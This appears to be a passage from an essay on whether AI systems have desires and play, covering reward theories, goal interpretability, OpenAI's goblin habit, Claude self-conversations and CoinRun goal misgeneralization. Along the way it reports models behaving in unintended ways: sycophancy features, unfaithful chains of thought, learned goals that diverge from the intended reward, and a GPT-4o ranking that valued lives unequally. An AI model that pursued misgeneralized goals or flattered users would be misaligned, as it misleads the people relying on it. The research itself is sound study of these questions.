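Theories of desire also disagree about systems much simpler than a chatbot. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) discusses DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. DQN receives the screen image, with any change in the score as its reward, and chooses among the moves available to a human player.

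DQN estimates how much future reward each move will lead to. It writes this estimate as Q(*s*, *a*) for a move *a* in a situation *s*. After each move, it calculates an error:

error = R + γ Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

R is the reward the program has just received, and Q(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best move in the new situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then shifts its old estimate in the direction of the error.

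Suppose a game offers a coin worth 10 points, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing, which opens a door worth 100. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. The first time it opens the door, the error is 100, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 50. The next time it takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0 = 45, so its estimate for taking the key rises to 22.5. Its estimate for the coin can't exceed 10, so the program now prefers the key, which earns no points itself, because it leads to the door.

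Butlin takes this sensitivity to later consequences as the mark of an agent. He contrasts DQN with AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs by comparing its answers with the correct ones. AlexNet's label for one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next, so it cannot learn to do one thing for the sake of another, and it has a function, as a heart does, but no goal. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

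Suppose engineers stop training DQN by fixing its weights and disconnecting the part that calculates errors, then let it keep playing. It still takes the key and opens the door, but whether it still *wants* points depends on the theory of desire.

On the action-based theory, a program that desired points before it stopped learning still desires them, because it is as disposed as ever to do what leads to points. Butlin's account of agency gives a similar result, since it requires a history of learning, which the program still has.

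A representationalist asks whether anything in DQN represents a high score as an outcome to bring about. Its estimates for moves, such as 22.5 for taking the key, might guide it without any state that represents the goal. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin regards the goals of standard reinforcement learning systems as only implicit in their reward signals. If that is right, DQN may never have wanted points in the representationalist's sense. A different program might represent winning and use that representation to plan its moves. It would then want to win for as long as the representation kept driving its moves. The end of training makes no difference in either case.

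Schroeder developed the reward theory of desire. The abstract of his 2006 article *Desire* gives its central claim, that desires open us to reward-based learning. According to the review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his argument starts from the everyday idea that a reward is something a person desires. Scientists have a theory of reward as a signal that drives learning. If the everyday and scientific ideas of reward refer to the same thing, the theory of learning also explains what desire is. Someone could resist this conclusion by arguing that "reward" might have separate everyday and technical meanings.

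In the version that Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly, desiring something means that one's reward system treats it as a reward when one gets it. DQN's learning machinery treats points this way during training. Once the engineers disconnect that machinery, a point changes nothing in the program, so the theory seems to imply that DQN no longer wants points, even though it plays exactly as before. If they had only paused the training, a supporter of the theory could say that the desire was still there but inactive, like a sleeping person's.

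*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) changes the definition so that to desire something is, roughly, for the reward system to *predict* that it will be rewarding. DQN keeps its predictions when training ends, which suggests that it keeps its desire too. But Pober's definition is about organisms, and a supporter might argue that estimates no longer belong to a reward system once nothing can correct them.

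These theories lead to different conclusions about DQN even though its workings are completely known, so more research on it would not settle the dispute. Cases where people already agree about who wants what are more useful. An illness might leave a woman unable to learn from rewards, yet she might still walk to the same café every morning, ask for directions if the road is closed and complain if the coffee has run out. It would be odd to say that she no longer wants coffee. This counts against the original reward theory unless its supporters can explain her behaviour as habit, and asking for directions does not look like habit.

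The same issue arises for chatbots, whose weights do not change while people use them. On the original reward theory, the assistant may have wanted approval during training and nothing by the time it made the pun. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a parallel argument about belief. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that someone believes something only if they can revise it in response to strong evidence, and fixed weights seem to rule this out. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from the text of a conversation, and that its activations change accordingly. A supporter of the reward theory might likewise look for learning within the conversation. If the user's laughter at one joke made the assistant favour similar jokes later, laughter might be acting as a reward.

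### A log of what the system wants

Applying the internal-state view to a language model requires a way to find the model's goals. Chalmers calls for a research programme, which he names propositional interpretability, to identify a system's propositional attitudes from its internal workings and any relevant facts about its surroundings. Beliefs, desires and intentions are propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as *the user is amused*.

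He traces the idea to a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from those facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody will ever know that much about a person, but researchers can come much closer with a neural network, because they can record its activations and see what it would do under different conditions.

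Chalmers proposes trying to build a "thought logging" system, which would list another system's attitudes as they change. In his example, the log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to a certain square will probably win, the further goal of making that move, and then the move. For the coding assistant, a log might show the goal that the user be amused, then a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that a joke about a snake would amuse them. If the assistant made puns out of habit, the log would contain no goal about the user's amusement.

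A complete log is impossible, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or Paris is in Spain, and endlessly many similar things. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or important. He would also like the log to show which attitudes led to which others. Those links would help explain the pun, because the goal of amusing the user might be active in the assistant without being the reason it made the pun.

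Existing methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. In one experiment, researchers found the part of a model most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed it so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had changed something narrower than a person's belief.

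A more basic problem with using probes to find goals is that researchers have no record of what a language model wants. When they trained a probe for the Othello board, they could compare its predictions with the actual positions of the pieces. Without a similar record for goals, they cannot tell a probe for "wants to amuse" from a probe for "is about to make a joke".

Sparse autoencoders avoid the need for a separate probe for every fact. They break a model's activations down into a very large number of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers applied one with 34 million features to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found features that seemed to correspond to things like the Golden Gate Bridge, as well as a feature that was active when the model was being sycophantic. As Chalmers observes, people can flatter others without having the idea of flattery in mind, so this feature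 might mark a manner of speaking rather than a goal. A concept is also not a complete thought. If the features for "user" and "laughing" are both active, the assistant might want the user to laugh, expect it, or be trying to prevent it.

A written chain of thought, by contrast, comes in whole sentences and may name a goal outright, but it often leaves out or misstates what influenced the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a newer technique, activation oracles, in which researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. A researcher could ask an oracle what the assistant was trying to do when it wrote the pun, but would still need to check the answer against other evidence.

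Chalmers says that the programme can use "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense. This is his answer to critics who may object that a system without a mind has no attitudes for researchers to log. Generalized attitudes are close to his quasi-desires, but researchers can define them partly by what happens inside the system. Whether some of them are also genuine desires is a separate question, which he thinks may be partly a dispute about words.

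Researchers could try to create the missing record of goals by training a model to pursue a goal they choose and then testing whether their methods detect it. They would know which behaviour they had rewarded, but they would need other evidence that the training had produced a goal and not a habit.

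## Whether jokes and play are spontaneous

People are especially inclined to credit a chatbot with motives of its own when it jokes unexpectedly. They may call the joke spontaneous, but the word can mean at least four things. A joke is unrequested if nobody asked for it, unintended if the developer did not mean the system to joke in that way, unrewarded if nothing in training favoured it, and intrinsically motivated if the system makes it for its own sake.

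These questions can have different answers, as with a dog that begs at the table. Its owners never asked it to beg or meant to teach it to, but they taught it by dropping scraps, and it begs to get more. A hotel pianist plays what guests request and gets paid for it, but she may also play because she loves it. No one requested the coding assistant's pun about the tail, but that leaves the other three questions open.

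### Where the goblins came from

The best-documented case of a chatbot's playful habit resembles the dog's. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. "Goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52%.

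OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, but the next spring GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures more often still. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes complaints that the word was turning up in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI noticed that the goblins clustered among people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The system prompt for that personality asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Relative to their number, they therefore had

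(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as other answers.

The prompt asked for playfulness and didn't mention goblins, so OpenAI looked for a cause in training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward signal stood out, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. We can't tell from this comparison whether the signal rewarded the words themselves or a playful style in which they often appeared, but training would have made mentions of goblins more likely in either case.

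OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, if goblins went from appearing in 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to 4 in 100, they might have gone from 1 in 10,000 other answers to 4 in 10,000. OpenAI thinks further training then reinforced the habit. Developers often train a model on selected answers written by models, and many such answers in the training data for GPT-5.5 contained goblins or gremlins. Mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a habit, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

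OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 even without the Nerdy prompt. In its Codex instructions, OpenAI therefore told the model not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo noticed that this instruction appeared twice.

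Programmers using Codex had not asked for goblins, and OpenAI had not intended the model to mention them. Training had nevertheless rewarded the word, although only in answers in another style. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model used the word for its own sake or to amuse anyone. A person trying to amuse a colleague would probably notice when a repeated joke was no longer funny. OpenAI does not report whether the model mentioned goblins less often to users who disliked them, which would have been better evidence of an intention to amuse than the total number of mentions.

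The account also doesn't explain why the creatures appeared in the first place. A reward can make an answer more common only if the model already gives it occasionally, so the model must have mentioned goblins before the reward made them more frequent. Some users had noticed the habit months before the programmer Simon Willison gave the model a goblin nickname in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* (2025). His post, which came out two months before GPT-5.1, has been suggested as the source, but the earlier sightings make that unlikely. A likelier source is the large amount of writing in which programmers blame gremlins for faults and fans of fantasy games talk about goblins. A model asked to sound nerdy might well draw on that writing, but nobody has traced the first goblins to particular texts.

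It is also unclear what spread from the Nerdy answers to the others. Reused text could have carried a few words from one model to the next. Or, if the persona selection model is right, rewarding whimsical answers under one prompt could have made the Assistant a slightly more whimsical character under other prompts too. In that case, other kinds of whimsy, such as mock-heroic descriptions of bugs, should have become more common along with the goblins. The raccoons and pigeons suggest that more than one word spread, but they might also have been in the reused text.

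### From a Jedi joke to new puns

In 2022 a joke helped convince Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He had been asking LaMDA which religion it would follow if it were a religious official in various places. It might answer Southern Baptist for Alabama and Catholic for Brazil. When he asked about Israel, where he thought any answer would show bias, LaMDA replied that it would belong to the one true religion, the Jedi Order. Lemoine concluded that LaMDA had recognised a trick question and had a sense of humour.

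He had not asked for a joke, but Google had in effect intended LaMDA to make some. Its raters marked whether replies were interesting, which included being witty, and Google used these ratings to train LaMDA and to choose among its possible replies. The joke was also an old one, as about 390,000 people in England and Wales had given their religion as Jedi in the 2001 census. LaMDA's reply is impressive for how well it suited an awkward question. To tell whether LaMDA had recognised the awkwardness, we would need to know how often it also mentioned the Jedi in reply to easy questions.

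In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. About 90% of the 1,008 jokes they received were versions of the same 25, all of which were already easy to find online. The most common, told 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. The top four made up about half of the total, while many others appeared fewer than 20 times each. Jentzsch and Kersting had suspected that ChatGPT might be picking jokes from a fixed list, but if it had picked evenly from a list of 25, each would have appeared about 40 times.

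ChatGPT told these jokes on request. Their lack of variety is weaker evidence against a motive to amuse than it seems, because each conversation was with a new person and ChatGPT had no memory of the previous one. A person in that position might sensibly tell the joke that had made most people laugh, and would then repeat it more often than ChatGPT did.

ChatGPT could produce a joke about a man who put his watch in the blender to make time fly, and another about a man who put his money in the freezer because he wanted cold hard cash. But twice, when Jentzsch and Kersting asked it for jokes, it produced a version in which the man put his money in the blender to make time fly, which loses the link between a watch and time that made the original funny. When they asked it to explain jokes, it did well with real ones but also invented explanations for jokes that made no sense. These mistakes show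 that ChatGPT was bad at telling whether a joke worked. They are weaker evidence that it wasn't trying to amuse people, since a person can be keen to amuse and bad at it.

*Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) compared models with paid workers at removing humour from text. The models did this better than the workers but struggled to write anything funny themselves. The researchers suggested that training a model to predict likely words encourages it to replace a surprising twist with something reasonable. If so, a good new joke would be some evidence that something besides prediction helped produce it.

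Models have since improved. *HumorRank* (2026) ranked nine of them by setting their jokes against each other in pairs, with other language models as judges. It used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a strength *s* so that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 in three contests out of four. Two judges' rankings of the nine models had a Kendall correlation of 0.889, so if there were no ties, they disagreed about the order of only two of the 36 pairs. When both jokes were funny, people agreed with the judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

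Small models with special training did as well as much larger ones. The better jokes used devices such as incongruity, conciseness and escalation more skilfully. Developers can apparently train a model to be funny much as they train it to write working code. Such a ranking measures how good the jokes are but is little evidence of motive, since a professional gag writer may not care whether anyone laughs at a joke once it has been sold.

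In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model and its tests, Anthropic writes that its Opus models mostly recycled puns from the internet, whereas Mythos Preview wrote some that seemed new, such as "The cartographer's marriage fell apart. Too much projection." The repetition seen in 2023 is no longer a fair description of what models can do, although nobody can be sure that a pun has never appeared online.

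The same card includes remarks by a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's employees talk to on Slack. It is instructed to reply when addressed or when it has something thoughtful or funny to add. When an employee asked which training run it would undo, it chose the one that taught it to say it had no preferences. The employee had not asked for a joke, but whoever wrote the instructions intended it to make jokes in general. Whether training rewarded jokes like this is not public.

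Anthropic also looked up the bot's record of its decision to post the reply. The bot had given itself 8 out of 10 for a joke that answered the question by showing why it was hard to answer. Rating jokes before posting them, and withholding the weak ones, would take more than a habit of joking. But the bot's instructions told it to judge whether it had something funny to say, and the company had picked out its favourite quotations. As with the ape Washoe's "water bird", we would need to see the failures. If the bot also gave 8 out of 10 to its dull remarks, the rating played little part in choosing what to post.

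### When nobody sets a task

A request for a joke tells a model what to do, so researchers have also looked at what models do without a task. For its May 2025 system card, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4, gave them only open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90 to 100% of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and most conversations then turned to cosmic unity, with Sanskrit words, emoji and messages that were blank or described silence. On average, the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times in a conversation and "dance" 60 times, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

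Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, borrowing the mathematical term "attractor" for a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave the model a task or role, including harmful ones. In one of these tests, the model started by setting up a criminal network and was writing about a gateless gate by the end.

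Nobody requested the topic, and Anthropic says it emerged without intentional training, but it may still have been rewarded. OpenAI did not mean to reward goblins either, and it discovered that it had only when it compared scores for answers with and without them. If raters liked Claude to be warm, curious and appreciative, two copies could push each other a long way in that direction. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, the interviewer calls the process "some sort of feedback loop". If each message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the conversation would be about twice as effusive after 7 messages and 17 times as effusive after 30, even though each reply might seem only a little warmer than the last.

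Claude's behaviour when it could leave a conversation is evidence that it did not seek bliss for its own sake. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude stop talking whenever they liked, they did so after about 7 turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual stage. If they had been seeking bliss, they would probably have continued. They may not have foreseen where the conversation would lead, but in that case they were not aiming at bliss. Much of the bliss may have arisen because two polite systems were made to keep talking after they had finished.

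Later models behaved differently when given the same freedom. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations with each of several models, again for 30 turns. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of the conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation or later. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, while Opus 4.5 used 0.2.

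When copies of Mythos Preview talked to each other, they mostly discussed their uncertainty about their own experience. In 55% of the conversations, they ended up repeatedly discussing why they could not stop. In one, they wrote a sonnet together about a function that calls itself. They then said goodbye repeatedly, each promising to let the other have the last word, until one sent a turtle.

The differences between versions suggest that the topics come from training, though training could have produced a real interest in them. Anthropic says it is unclear when such differences amount to personality and when they are only trained style. It is more telling that all the models lacked direction when nobody gave them an objective. Some pairs invented a small task or question, but they dropped it within a few turns. Children often do the same with games they make up, so this does not rule out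 play, but it does make it harder to argue that the models already had an interest of their own and only needed the freedom to follow it.

The most playful behaviour in the card came from a test in which a user repeatedly sent only the word "hi". In informal trials, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had threatened to stop responding and had then replied "[No response]", while Opus 4 had offered a fun fact about each number as the count went up. Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic tested this way on a larger scale. Its replies expressed puzzlement for about seven turns. It then began something like a newsletter or a serial story, which it continued for 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. One story followed eleven animals from Hi-topia on a quest to defeat "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Another included a shelf of prime numbers with names like Gerald and Maureen.

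Nobody had requested these stories, and Anthropic does not say that it intended them or report which rewards might have encouraged them. A general reward for lively and varied answers could have been enough. Anthropic calls the stories a "self-entertainment strategy", but that name assumes that the model wrote them to entertain itself, which an observer would have to show. Mythos Preview had to reply to every "hi", and it often tried to get the user to say something else or invited another "hi". It might therefore have written the stories to get a better message or to hold the user's attention, or they might just be the sort of text that comes next when a patient writer receives the same word fifty times.

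### How biologists recognise play

Biologists face a similar problem with animals, which cannot explain why they chase leaves. In *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005), the biologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria, all of which a behaviour must meet to count as play. The criteria let him look for play in animals whose feelings people disagree about. One of his cases was a Nile softshell turtle at the National Zoo in Washington that pushed balls around its tank.

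Burghardt's first criterion for play is that the behaviour does not fully serve its usual function where it occurs. A kitten that pounces on a leaf, for example, gets nothing to eat. The stories about Hi-topia seem to qualify because they solved no problem for the user. But they may have served a chatbot's usual function of giving people replies they like, since someone who keeps typing "hi" may enjoy a serial. A goblin metaphor in a technical explanation may not qualify either, because it can help to explain.

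Burghardt also requires the behaviour to be spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding *or* done for its own sake. A chatbot's behaviour may have some of these properties without the others. If being unrequested is enough to make a story spontaneous, Mythos Preview easily meets the criterion, but this doesn't show whether it told the story for its own sake. The loose list was adequate for turtles because they have no developer or system prompt, and nobody had trained them on descriptions of play.

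Play must differ from the serious version of an activity, for example by being exaggerated or incomplete. Puppies bite without breaking the skin. A newsletter with no news and a solemn ceremony for the fortieth "hi" are good parallels. An animal must also repeat the behaviour, but not in a rigid form, which rules out the pacing of a caged tiger. The "hi" stories followed a similar course each time but had different characters and plots. ChatGPT's scarecrow and OpenAI's goblins came back in much the same form whatever the conversation, and a conversation that ends in thousands of spirals looks more like pacing than play.

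Finally, the animal must be relaxed, meaning adequately fed, healthy and not under threat. A language model is never hungry, so in one sense it always meets this condition, and in another the condition does not apply. The condition is useful for animals because many play less when food is short, which shows that play gives way to more urgent needs. The nearest equivalent would be for Mythos Preview to drop its story as soon as the user had a real problem. Anthropic says the model often expressed enthusiasm for answering any message other than "hi", but this only describes what it wrote.

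The "hi" stories therefore look a good deal more like animal play than the goblins do. But we can't learn much more from Burghardt's criteria, because a system trained on human writing, unlike a turtle, can produce the outward signs of play by imitating people who were playing.

Psychologists who study intrinsic motivation in people often use a more direct method. They pay someone to do puzzles, stop paying, then leave the person alone with the puzzles and some magazines to see which they choose. If the person keeps doing puzzles without pay, that is evidence that they enjoy them. This part of the method does not carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot in ordinary use receives no reward for anything, including the goblins it continued to produce.

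The choice between activities carries over better to models. Anthropic gave pairs of tasks to Claude Opus 4 and told it to do whichever it preferred. It tended to choose tasks that left it free to decide what to do over tasks with detailed instructions, and one of its highest-rated tasks was to design a whimsical deep-sea creature. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 preferred creative and narrative tasks more strongly than Opus 4.8 did. These choices are better evidence than a single story, because the model gave up one task to do another. But the researchers had told it to choose, and training may have made "write a story" the more natural answer. A better test would make the creative task take slightly more effort, for instance by requiring the model to fill in a tedious form first.

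### Agents built to be curious

With one kind of AI system, "for its own sake" has an exact meaning, because engineers have built it in. Most reinforcement learning gives an agent a reward from outside, such as points in a game. Deepak Pathak and colleagues instead built an agent that got a reward whenever it failed to predict what would happen next, as they described in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). The reward at time *t* is

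r = (η / 2) × ‖ predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′) ‖²

Here *s′* is the next situation, and φ(*s′*) is a short list of numbers that summarises it. The double bars mean the distance between the predicted summary and the real one, and η is a number that scales the reward.

Suppose that the agent opens a door, expects the summary (2, 5) and gets (2, 1). The squared distance is 16, so with η = 1 the reward is 8. The agent learns from the mistake, and the next time it expects (2, 2). The squared distance is now 1 and the reward only 0.5. Once it can predict what is behind the door, it gets nothing for opening it and does better to try somewhere else. With no reward from the game itself, an agent of this kind learned to get more than 30% of the way through the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

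In this engineering sense, the agent explores for exploration's sake, because it receives no outside reward for exploring. Nobody tells it where to go either. But its designers intended it to explore and set up a reward for it at every step. Motivation can therefore be intrinsic even when there is a reward, depending on what the reward is for.

Yuri Burda and colleagues tested a weakness of this design in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They put an agent in a maze with a television that showed random images, and let it change the channel. The agent cannot learn to predict random images. If a spot on the screen has the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0, and the squared error is 1 every time. The agent therefore keeps getting a reward from the television long after it has learned to predict the rest of the maze. In the experiment, the television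 greatly slowed the agent's progress towards the goal.

The agent had only ever been rewarded for surprise, which its designers had called curiosity. That is a more accurate description than addiction to television. A curious person gets bored with static because there is nothing to learn from it. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding *improvement* in prediction. The agent would then get no reward for an error that stayed at 1 from one day to the next, but a large reward for the door, where its error fell from 16 to 1. It would get little reward for staying at the television.

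Researchers can state what these agents explore for because they wrote the reward, and they can check it by putting a television in the maze. None of the chatbots described above is known to have had a comparable reward for joking. The Nerdy reward scored the style of finished text, regardless of whether the model found goblins interesting or anyone laughed at them. If a chatbot has a motive to amuse, training must have produced it indirectly, and researchers have to look for it in the chatbot's behavior.

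### When a joke falls flat

Seeking surprise and seeking to learn looked the same in an ordinary maze, but different when there was a television. A failed joke can similarly show whether an assistant jokes out of habit or to amuse, because only a motive to amuse gives it a reason to try something else.

A joke that the user misses is a better test than one the user objects to. If the user writes "please stop making puns", an obedient system will stop whether or not it cares about amusing anyone. If the user misses the joke, they might respond to the line about the tail with "What tail? Is there still a bug?" The assistant then has evidence that the pun failed but no instruction about what to do next, and the three explanations make different predictions.

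| What drives the jokes | After the user laughs | After the user mistakes the pun for a bug report | After the user asks for no more puns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of punning | More puns | More puns | Perhaps more puns |
| A habit, plus obedience | More puns | More puns | No puns |
| A motive to amuse | More puns, or similar jokes | A plainer kind of joke, or a wait for a better moment | Some other kind of joke, if it seems welcome |

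Researchers would also have to allow for ordinary variety, since Mythos Preview changes its characters and plots from one conversation to the next even when nothing has failed. Suppose an assistant switches from puns to another kind of joke in 60 out of 100 conversations after a pun fails. If it also switches in 55 out of 100 after a pun succeeds, failure made hardly any difference. If it switches in only 20 out of 100 after a success, the failure probably caused most of those 60 switches.

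An assistant is less likely to have copied its response to a failed joke from its training text when the reason for the failure is unfamiliar. For example, a user might mention that software is reading the answers aloud, so puns that depend on spelling are lost. An assistant that switched to puns that work by ear would be responding to the reason for the failure, and it is unlikely to have seen many examples of that.

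None of the published cases includes this comparison. Users' complaints about goblins reached OpenAI, but OpenAI does not report how the model responded when someone complained directly to the model. The person who typed "hi" sent the same word after every episode, so Mythos Preview got no feedback on which episodes were good or bad.

Even an assistant that passed might be joking to win approval. To find out, researchers could tell it that a certain user laughs at its jokes but has to give lower ratings to any answer that contains one. If the assistant keeps joking with that user, it is more likely to want the laugh than the rating. To show that it jokes for the joke's own sake, they would also need to test whether it keeps joking when it expects no laugh.

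## Whether the goal persists when circumstances change

Researchers can test almost any claim about a system's goals by finding two goals that both fit everything the system has done so far, building a situation in which those goals call for different actions, and seeing what the system does. A failed joke tests a motive to amuse in this way. Observing more situations in which both goals call for the same action doesn't help. If an assistant whose goal is laughter and an assistant whose goal is approval would both have made the same thousand jokes, those jokes don't change the odds between the two goals.

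### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and none for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. To an observer, a trained agent would have seemed to want the coin, but an agent whose goal was to reach the wall, or just to keep moving right, would have played the same way and earned the same reward.

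When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its goal could have been either to reach the end wall or to move right. The researchers then built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. An agent that wanted to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one went through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "it wants to move right" was the better description.

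The agent learned to move right, a goal the designers hadn't intended and hadn't rewarded for its own sake. It could learn this because the reward was consistent with several goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them throughout the level.

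Langosco and colleagues got similar results in other games. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them had nothing to open. The agent had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake.

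The test has a weakness because actions depend on beliefs as well as desires. An agent that wanted coins but couldn't recognise one in the middle of a level would also have run past it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why this matters more for language models than for animals. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and work out from its actions what it believes. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its desires and its beliefs. If the assistant keeps punning after the user asks "What tail?", it may not care about amusing anyone, or it may not have realised that the joke failed. Researchers could check by giving the same model a separate copy of the conversation and asking whether the user understood the joke.

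### How researchers fit a utility to choices

Researchers can't build a new maze for every goal a language model might have, so many ask models to choose between outcomes instead. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models, asked each model which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

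They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that ranks the outcomes and reproduces the choices. Since models sometimes answer the same question differently, each outcome *x* gets a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of a single number. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1, a goldfish has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit some of the choices, and the researchers see how well they predict the rest.

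Such a ranking is possible only if the preferences don't form a circle, such as preferring the parrot to the goldfish, the goldfish to a cat, and the cat to the parrot. Answering by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all such trios, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found circles less than 1% of the time. The utilities also predicted some of the models' answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. On such questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

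Some of the rankings were probably not what any developer wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny favouring any country if asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues show that these models' choices are far from random, and conclude that value systems have emerged in them "in a meaningful sense". But a film critic can rank 500 films consistently without wanting to watch any of them tonight. Similarly, a model's consistent ranking might be a set of judgements about which outcomes are better, and a system could make such judgements without being disposed to bring any of those outcomes about.

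### When one ranking is not enough

Later work casts doubt even on the consistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four kinds of comparison. In one kind, the models judged which joke was funnier for every pair in a set of 50. Each comparison was repeated in four wordings and both orders. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

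The known effects of wording and order on models' judgements do not explain these results. When Chawla and colleagues considered only answers to one wording in one order, the choices were still more inconsistent than a single ranking with random noise would allow. Their test assumes equal noise for every item, whereas the formula in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so failing the test doesn't by itself rule out that formula. A stable circle like the one with the athlete does rule it out, because under the formula the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time, and the means cannot form a circle.

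Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent. Suppose the assistant uses one of three rankings at random: puns, understatement, slapstick; understatement, slapstick, puns; or slapstick, puns, understatement. Puns then beat understatement, understatement beats slapstick, and slapstick beats puns, each two times out of three. The overall preferences are circular even though every ranking is consistent. Political theorists have long known that this can happen when people vote. In the study, a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than one ranking did. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the runaway car, but jokes required about three.

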